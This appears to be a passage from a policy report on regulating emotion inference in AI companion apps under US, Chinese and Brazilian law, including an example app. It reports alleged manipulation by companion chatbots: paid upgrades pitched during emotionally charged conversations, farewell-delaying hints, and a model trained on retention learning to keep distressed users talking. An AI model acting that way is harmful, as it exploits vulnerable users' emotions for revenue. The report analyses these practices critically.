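Outside groups have made more direct allegations about emotion than the FTC has. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate HireVue, whose software scored job applicants from video interviews. HireVue claimed to assess qualities such as emotional intelligence, partly from facial movements. EPIC argued that the scoring was unproven and that applicants could not see how it worked. It also accused HireVue of falsely denying that it used facial recognition. The FTC took no public action. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. The complaint may have contributed to that decision, but HireVue also faced criticism from elsewhere.

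The complaint against Replika is closer to the case of the example app. In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance and two other groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the maker of the companion app. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists the 67-page complaint among a series of legal actions against companion apps. The groups alleged that Luka advertised benefits it could not support and designed the app to create emotional dependence. They also alleged that Replika characters suggested paid upgrades during emotionally or sexually charged conversations. If so, the timing could reflect inferred emotion or a simple rule triggered by the topic, and only an examination of the software or a paired-input test could show which. The FTC has not announced any action on the complaint.

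The Snap case went further inside the government. In January 2025 the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, to the Department of Justice over alleged risks and harms to young users. A referral carries more weight than an outside complaint because it means a majority of the voting commissioners believed Snap was breaking the law or about to, but it does not establish that Snap did so. The FTC did not publish the complaint, and the Department of Justice does not appear to have filed one. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair a few days later, opposed the referral in a public statement. Eight months after the referral, the FTC under Ferguson sent its chatbot orders to seven companies, including Snap.

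The FTC does not appear to have based any order on emotion inference itself. Rite Aid's software identified faces, and Cox's service made no inferences. The nearest precedent for a distress score used in advertising may be the 2023 case against BetterHelp, an online counselling company. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had promised to keep users' health information private, then shared it with Facebook and others for advertising. Because the allegation concerned a broken promise, the FTC did not need to show that the advertisements exploited anyone's feelings.

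### The "national nanny" objection

Some critics think the FTC is already doing too much. Keith Fentonmiller's Techdirt article *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the agency's AI policy with its 1978 proposal to limit television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. The Washington Post's editorial board wrote at the time that the plan would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny", and Congress later restricted the agency's powers.

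Fentonmiller was responding to a proposed policy statement about accuracy, not to action on emotion or companion apps. On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed to treat AI companies as potentially deceptive if they steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed ideological aims. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that a company could be deceiving users even if it altered the answers to comply with a state law. The FTC invited public comments until the end of July and does not appear to have adopted a final version.

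Fentonmiller objects to the proposal because the FTC did not identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer. He also argues that choosing what a chatbot says is editing, which the First Amendment protects, and cites Supreme Court decisions on video games and social media. In 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the content of the news. ZwillGen, a law firm, adds the technical objection that developers have to train a model to be accurate, as they train everything else it does, so it has no natural, accurate state for them to distort.

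The FTC responds that AI companies created the expectation themselves. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the agency quotes the companies' marketing as evidence that they promise the best answer available. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reports that the FTC also cites an AI developer's finding that people accept answers unchecked more than 90% of the time. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that a company could avoid the problem by telling users clearly and repeatedly about its other aims.

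This defence of the accuracy proposal is only partly convincing. People rarely check chatbots' answers, which shows that they rely on chatbots, but not what they believe about how companies shape the answers. The FTC would also have to judge whether an answer departs from the truth for ideological reasons, and this would draw it into political disputes that it is badly placed to settle.

The objection is much weaker against a case about emotion-aware targeting. If a company says it uses a distress score only for safety and then uses it to sell mattresses, the FTC can check the claim against the company's logs without judging anyone's opinions. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. The 1978 proposal was a general rule about lawful advertisements, whereas an unfairness case against one app would need evidence of injury under the test that Congress later wrote to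 restrain the agency.

The free speech argument is stronger when the FTC objects to what a character says. If an order told a company how warmly its character may answer a lonely person, a court might well treat it as regulating speech. A narrower order that forbade the company to use the distress score to choose paid suggestions, but didn't restrict what the character says, would be more likely to survive an appeal.

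### The example app

The FTC could challenge several of the companion app's practices, and each would need different evidence:

| Practice | More promising test | Most important evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The privacy notice says the score is only for safety, but the app also uses it to time suggestions | Deception | The notice, the software that reads the score, and signs that users care |
| The company tells advertisers that it reaches distressed users | Deception of the advertisers | How many flagged users are really distressed |
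| The app secretly withholds discounts from distressed users | Deception or unfairness | Offers to matched accounts and the total that users overpaid |
| The app openly times suggestions to distress and lets users turn this off | Unfairness, but a weak case | Losses among users too dependent to use the switch |
| The character hints at "one more thing" after a goodbye | Unfairness | Money or health lost because people stayed |

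The false privacy notice is by far the easiest to prove. An express claim about how an app uses people's distress is almost certainly material, but the assessor can also test whether it is. A company could show half its new users an accurate notice and the other half the same notice without the sentence about advertising, then compare how many agree. If 60% accept the shorter notice and 50% the accurate one, a test with about 385 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For ethical reasons, the app should not use anyone's score for advertising during the test.

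As the Cox case shows, advertisers also count as consumers for this purpose. If the company sold them access to "users in distress", the ordinary detector would be wrong about seven in ten of the sessions it flagged. A claim that the detector is "89.5% accurate" would be true, but advertisers would probably take it to mean that nine in ten flagged users were distressed. Correcting the claim would protect the advertisers' money but would not help the users.

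To show unfairness, the assessor has to measure injury, and extra sales are not enough because some people will be glad they bought the product. The three-armed advertising trial can supply a better figure if the company also asks buyers a week later whether they regret the purchase. Suppose that, among flagged users, 2.0% buy without adaptation and a tenth of those regret it. With adaptation, 3.5% buy and a fifth regret it. The share of flagged users with a regretted purchase then rises from 0.2% to 0.7%:

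135,000 × (0.007 − 0.002) = 675 extra regretted purchases a month

At $20 each, that comes to $13,500 a month, or $162,000 a year. The trial would need about 2,800 flagged users per arm to detect a rise of this size. There is no fixed threshold for substantial injury, and a court might consider this amount small for an app with a million users. The $4 surcharge discussed under the AI Act is a stronger case, because the FTC can add small losses together.

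The farewell experiments are useful but incomplete evidence of injury. Staying in a conversation after deciding to leave is what Atleson meant by acting against one's own goals, but an extra 82 seconds of chat is not a substantial injury. The assessor would need to show a resulting loss, such as subscription payments by people who had tried to cancel, purchases made during the prolonged session, or lost sleep that affected someone's health. Sadness or attachment would help explain how the injury happened but would probably not be enough without such a loss.

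Whether users could reasonably avoid the injury depends on what they know. Users cannot turn off a practice the app conceals, and the FTC's position in the Cox case suggests that a sentence in the terms of service would not fix this. A clear notice and a separate switch would make an unfairness case much harder to prove, at least for users who are able to act on them. The company could also point to benefits, such as comfort at night or a crisis line that appears in time. These benefits support detecting distress, but they do little to justify using the score for advertising, because the company could keep the crisis line without using the score to choose sponsored suggestions.

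The FTC does not have to show that most users suffered, so the assessor should also check the heaviest users separately for debts, self-harm or failed attempts to cancel. The assessor should then compare them with similar users who were randomly assigned a version of the app without the practice.

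## Applying US state laws and the rules of China and Brazil

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but several states let users sue companies themselves. State laws are also more specific. Illinois and Texas regulate the collection of faces and voices, Washington protects health data, and newer laws specify what companion apps must do when a user talks about suicide. Hardly any of these laws regulate affective inference itself, so an assessor has to match each one to the part of the product it covers.

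### Faces and voices in Illinois and Texas

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, in force since 2008, applies when a company collects a "voiceprint" or a scan of someone's face geometry. The company must first give written notice and obtain a written release, and must publish a schedule for deleting the data. People whose data it collects unlawfully can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted intentionally or recklessly. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that they don't have to show any further harm.

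Software can infer emotion without making a voiceprint, for example by measuring pitch and loudness, producing a distress score and keeping nothing that could identify the speaker. Courts have not settled whether the Illinois act covers such software. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the act covers only data capable of identifying someone. The same year, a federal judge in Illinois let job applicants proceed with claims over HireVue's analysis of their interview videos, although HireVue was scoring the applicants rather than identifying them.

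An assessor can test whether stored voice data could identify people. The company records each of 100 consenting users twice, and software tries to match each user's two recordings using only the stored measurements. Random guessing would be right about once in 100 attempts. If the software does much better than that, the measurements work as a voiceprint, even if the company calls them something else.

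Texas has a similar law, most of which has been in force since 2009. It requires notice and consent before a company captures a voiceprint or a record of face geometry for a commercial purpose. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its use of facial recognition. Since January 2026, Texas has exempted biometric data that companies use to develop or offer AI, unless the system's purpose is to identify a particular person. Most emotion models probably qualify for that exemption, so the Illinois law is the greater risk for a voice product.

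### Inferred health in Washington

Washington's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024, covers personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future mental health. It expressly includes health information that a company derives from other data by algorithms or machine learning. The act therefore covers a company's guess that someone is depressed as well as a diagnosis, whether the guess is based on typed messages or voice. As under the GDPR, the argument that the act applies is weak for a single inference of sadness one evening and strong for a month of "distressed" scores.

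A company needs consent to collect such data for anything beyond the service the user asked for. It needs separate consent to share the data, and a signed authorisation to sell them. Users can sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, but only for an injury to their "business or property". Someone who paid a surcharge because of a distress score has such an injury, but someone who was only upset by a well-timed advertisement does not.

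### Laws on companion apps

Companion laws apply to text and voice alike. The table compares five of them.

| Law | What it covers | Main duties | Who can sue | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Apps that remember users, ask unprompted questions about feelings and discuss personal matters | Detect suicidal or self-harm statements and refer the user to help; remind users every three hours that the app is not human | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | November 2025 |
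| California, SB 243 | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Crisis referrals; reminders to known minors every three hours to take a break | Injured users, for $1,000 per violation or their actual loss if greater | January 2026 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Human-like chatbots able to sustain a relationship | Detect risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence; avoid manipulative techniques with minors | Attorney general | January 2027 |
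| Washington, HB 2225 | Similar to California | Crisis protocol that includes eating disorders; hourly reminders and limits on engagement techniques for minors | Injured users and the attorney general | January 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Narrower, based on how the chatbot behaves | Crisis protocol; no simulated romance or emotional dependence with minors | Injured users | January 2027 |

An app has to do all three things in New York's definition to count as a companion, so a company might try to avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions about feelings. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) also defines "emotional recognition algorithms" to include software that works on text, so the term is broader than the EU's. But the statute uses the term only to describe what a companion may be built from, and does not restrict the algorithms themselves.

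Law firms disagree about what damages users can recover in Washington. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Washington among the states with statutory damages, which a user can claim without proving the size of a loss. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* says users can recover actual damages, which a court may increase up to threefold, subject to a $25,000 cap. Mondaq's account fits better with IAPP's *A view from DC*, which compares Washington's right to sue with the one in the My Health My Data Act and names Oregon as the state that adds statutory damages.

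Of the five laws, Connecticut's is the most interesting for the farewell test. Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires operators to take measures against techniques "intended to extend interaction" with a minor. These include excessive praise, simulated loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave or cut down, and requests for purchases to keep the relationship going. A character that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" to a 15-year-old is plainly using a listed technique. The hint of "one more thing" to say, which kept people in the experiments longest, fits less clearly because it simulates no distress. A regulator would have to argue that the company designed it to discourage the user from taking a break. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* also points out that terms such as "inappropriate emotional dependence" are vague.

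California's law has no such list. An earlier version of the bill would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required independent audits, according to the California Legislature's analysis, but the enacted text (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) contains neither. None of the companion provisions in California, New York or Connecticut stops a company from using what its crisis detector finds to choose advertisements, so any such limit has to come from other laws.

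### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction while imitating a person's character and way of communicating. In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Latham & Watkins considers it unlikely that the measures extend to providers based abroad.

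The draft, Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), would have required every provider to be able to recognise a user's state and assess the user's emotions and dependence. The final text, available in a full Japanese translation as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), drops that sentence and sets out what providers must do when they discover a problem:

| What the provider discovers | What it must do |
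|---|---|
| Extreme mood swings | Promptly produce calming replies that encourage the user to seek help |
| Clear signs of danger to life, or a major financial loss | Step in with help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Remind the user prominently that the content comes from AI |
| More than two hours of continuous use | Remind the user of the time, and again every two hours |

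A provider cannot lawfully avoid discovering problems by not looking for them, because Article 13 also requires it to identify risks to users promptly. Before launch, and again at 100,000 monthly users, it must file a safety assessment that covers how it recognises users in extreme situations, so it still needs a detector.

When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation. Unlike Connecticut's list, this rule also protects adults, and it covers the "one more thing" hint regardless of intent.

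The draft would also have required a human to take over any conversation in which a user clearly proposed suicide. The scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse (Singer and Sheehan 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*). The final text requires intervention but not a human takeover.

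Providers may not pass conversations to third parties without the user's clear consent or a legal basis, and users must be able to copy and delete their history. Training a model on sensitive personal information from conversations requires separate consent. The draft had required this consent for all conversation data, but Singer and Sheehan expected regulators to soften that rule because almost all Chinese companies train on users' conversations. A provider would clearly need the user's consent to send recent messages to an advertising partner. The provider's own use of a mood score is less tightly controlled. The Measures forbid psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests, so a regulator would have to show both the manipulation and the harm.

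The largest fine under China's rules is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. New York's maximum penalty reaches that amount in two days. The power to suspend a service is probably the greater threat. 杨 (2026) reports in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* that three large Chinese platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, suspended customisable features such as virtual romantic partners around the time the rules took effect.

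Regulators still have to decide when ordinary chat becomes "emotional interaction". Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards, has proposed that a system would have to meet two of three criteria: it actively recognizes emotion, that recognition affects its output, and it uses a structured empathetic style. The example app's distress score would meet the first two if it changed any replies, while a model that only sounds warm would meet just the third.

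Protecting more people can require providers to infer more about their users. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the Measures for classifying vulnerable users too simply and propose adding mental condition as a factor. This would help depressed adults whom rules for children and the elderly overlook, but providers would have to find out or guess who is depressed.

### The São Paulo metro case

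In 2018 ViaQuatro, which runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed advertising screens with cameras on its platform doors. Software detected the faces of people looking at the screens, estimated their age and gender, and classified their reactions as happy, dissatisfied, surprised or neutral. Passengers could opt out only by looking away or not taking the train.

Idec, a Brazilian consumer organisation, sued that August, and within weeks a judge ordered the cameras off. ViaQuatro argued that the system only counted faces and produced statistics, without identifying passengers or storing their images. In 2021 the trial court found that the company had captured passengers' images for commercial purposes without their consent, and awarded 100,000 reais in collective damages. In May 2023 the São Paulo state appeals court upheld the ruling and raised the award to 500,000 reais, then about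 $100,000. Brazil's higher courts may have reviewed the case since, which an assessor would need to check.

The argument that the software identified nobody might have succeeded under the Illinois act, as interpreted in *Zellmer*. It failed in São Paulo because the dispute was about using people's faces for market research without asking them. The court did not need to decide whether the software read emotions correctly or whether the advertisements worked better. The case is weaker authority on companion apps, because their users choose to talk to them and can read a notice first.

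Brazil's Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, in force since March 2026, forbids companies to use emotional analysis to target advertising at minors. The ban applies whatever data the analysis uses, so it covers mood inferred from typed messages, which the EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition leaves out.

### When a law requires detection

An app can refer a suicidal user to a crisis line only if its software detects that the user is suicidal. New York requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal statements, Connecticut requires "evidence-based methods", and China requires providers to respond to extreme moods as well. A ban on all affective inference would therefore forbid a safeguard that these laws require. The EU avoids this conflict at work and in schools by exempting medical and safety uses. A 2025 Illinois law comes close to creating it by forbidding licensed therapists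 to let AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. Read literally, the law would stop a therapist from using software that warns when a client's messages sound suicidal.

The American duties require much less than a general distress score, though. They concern what a user *expresses*, such as a statement about wanting to die. A company can comply by using a text classifier for suicide, self-harm and, in Connecticut, violence. It doesn't need to analyse tone of voice or typing rhythm, or to record that a user seemed slightly low on a particular day. A company that cites these laws to justify a continuous mood score overstates what they require.

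Even a narrow detector raises many false alarms, because suicidal statements are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users sent messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the same share applied to the example app's million users, 1,500 people would be at risk. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would find 1,350 of them and wrongly flag 9,985 other users, so about 12% of its alarms would be correct. That error rate is tolerable if the app shows a crisis number. If the app contacted relatives instead, it would needlessly alarm nearly 10,000 families, so a provider in China has good reason to have a person check each flag first.

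### Keeping the safety score away from sales

A company may have to detect distress. It can use several methods to keep the result from reaching the systems that sell things, but each has a weakness.

A purpose limit is a written rule that the distress score may be used only for safety. It fails when the purpose is loosely defined, because a manager can describe a discount for a distressed user, or a reminder to come back and chat, as support for the user's wellbeing. A better rule lists the permitted actions, such as displaying a crisis line, and forbids all others.

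Keeping the score in a separate database prevents casual reuse, but the information can remain elsewhere. If the general event log records that the app displayed a crisis line at 11:40 p.m., anyone who can read that log knows whom the detector flagged. The chat history is a bigger problem, because an advertising model given the same messages can infer the distress again.

Engineers can also deny advertising and retention software permission to read the score, but the score may still influence advertising or retention through the character. Suppose the language model receives the score so that it can answer gently, and the company then trains the model on whether users stay subscribed. The model could learn to keep distressed users talking, even though no retention software read the score. The company therefore has to exclude the score from the inputs of any model it trains on sales or engagement.

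A complete block also conflicts with a sensible protection, which is to show distressed users no advertisements at all, as OpenAI's ad policies promise for certain conversations. The safety software can do this by cancelling the advertisement before the app contacts its advertising partner. The partner may then learn to recognise distress from the missing requests. With the ordinary distress detector, about 30% of the sessions without advertisements would involve real distress. If the app also dropped advertisements from a random tenth of unflagged sessions, the share would fall to

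(40 + 1) / (135 + 86.5) = 18.5%

per 1,000 sessions, at the cost of the advertising revenue from those extra sessions. The partner would still learn something, since only 5% of all sessions involve distress.

Deleting scores quickly, for instance at the end of each session, stops them from accumulating into a label such as "prone to distress". Deletion achieves little if the company keeps backups, averages or the messages themselves, because it can then recalculate the scores. Some records must be kept, however. Connecticut requires a different response when a user whom the app has already referred for help expresses suicidal thoughts again, so the app must keep a record of the referral. From July 2027, California requires a yearly count of referrals, without anything that identifies users. A company can meet both requirements by storing the referral date in its safety system and keeping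 an anonymous tally, and can still delete the scores.

Finally, the company can log every program that reads the score, in a record that its product teams cannot edit. An auditor can compare the log with the list of permitted actions. But a program with a legitimate reason to read the score can pass it on, and the log will record only the original read. It also won't record cases where another model infers distress independently. Because the log is itself a list of distressed people, it needs pseudonyms and its own deletion date.

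These measures are much stronger together than separately, but they all control the movement of data. Only a test of the product's behaviour can show whether a user's distress still affects what the product sells.

### One national rule or fifty

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots. Ambrose wrote the report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose supporters include technology companies. She warns that a patchwork of state laws could complicate compliance while doing little to protect children. She favours parental controls, disclosure of paid content and measures for conversations about suicide, and opposes age checks for everyone, time limits and bans on targeted advertising.

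Some objections to these laws come from outside industry. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the Electronic Frontier Foundation among the opponents of SB 243. Supporters included the state's association of psychiatrists and, later, the children's media group Common Sense Media. The California Legislature's analysis described the bill as intended to fill a regulatory gap, because companion platforms had few meaningful safeguards. Singer and Sheehan see an advantage in governments trying different approaches, since California relies mainly on lawsuits and China mainly on technical requirements and central supervision, and nobody yet knows which works better.

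Some duties are easier than others to meet across states. One set of reminders, hourly for minors and every three hours for adults, would satisfy the intervals in New York, California and Connecticut. One crisis protocol could cover suicide, self-harm, violence and eating disorders. The limits on engagement are harder to reconcile. A reply that is lawful in California may break the law in Connecticut if the user is 17, so the company has to know the user's age and state. A company can avoid that problem by applying the strictest rule to everyone, roughly the outcome that supporters of the state laws want and opponents fear.

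Ambrose's case against banning targeted advertising is also compatible with a narrower rule. A law that kept crisis data out of advertising would still let companies target users by their interests, and it would make the detection she supports easier to trust.

Congress could replace the state laws but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has since contested every federal move to override state law. EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. An agency can sometimes override state law, but only with authority from Congress.

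Two drafts from 2026 would go further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would suspend state laws on AI *development*, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Companion laws mostly regulate how a company runs a finished product, so they might survive, depending on the final definitions. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the November midterm elections but sees a chance of a federal standard. Until Congress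 passes one, companies have to comply with existing state laws.

### The example app

The New York and California laws already cover the companion app if its character asks unprompted questions about feelings, and the other three will cover it from January 2027. Its largest single liability may be in Illinois. If 7,500 users there talk to it by voice, and the stored voice data work as voiceprints, collecting them without a written release could cost $7.5 million, at $1,000 per user.

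The company should replace the general "distressed" score with a narrower crisis detector, or at least separate the two. The assessor can then check the separation by running two tests with test accounts. In the first, the accounts send neutral messages while the company artificially sets the score to "distressed". If sponsored suggestions or discounts change, the score is influencing sales offers. The second is the paired-input test with the score disconnected, which shows whether any other part of the software is inferring distress. Detecting a rise in sponsored suggestions from 12% to 18% takes about 550 requests of each kind. The crisis line should stay connected to the real detector throughout.
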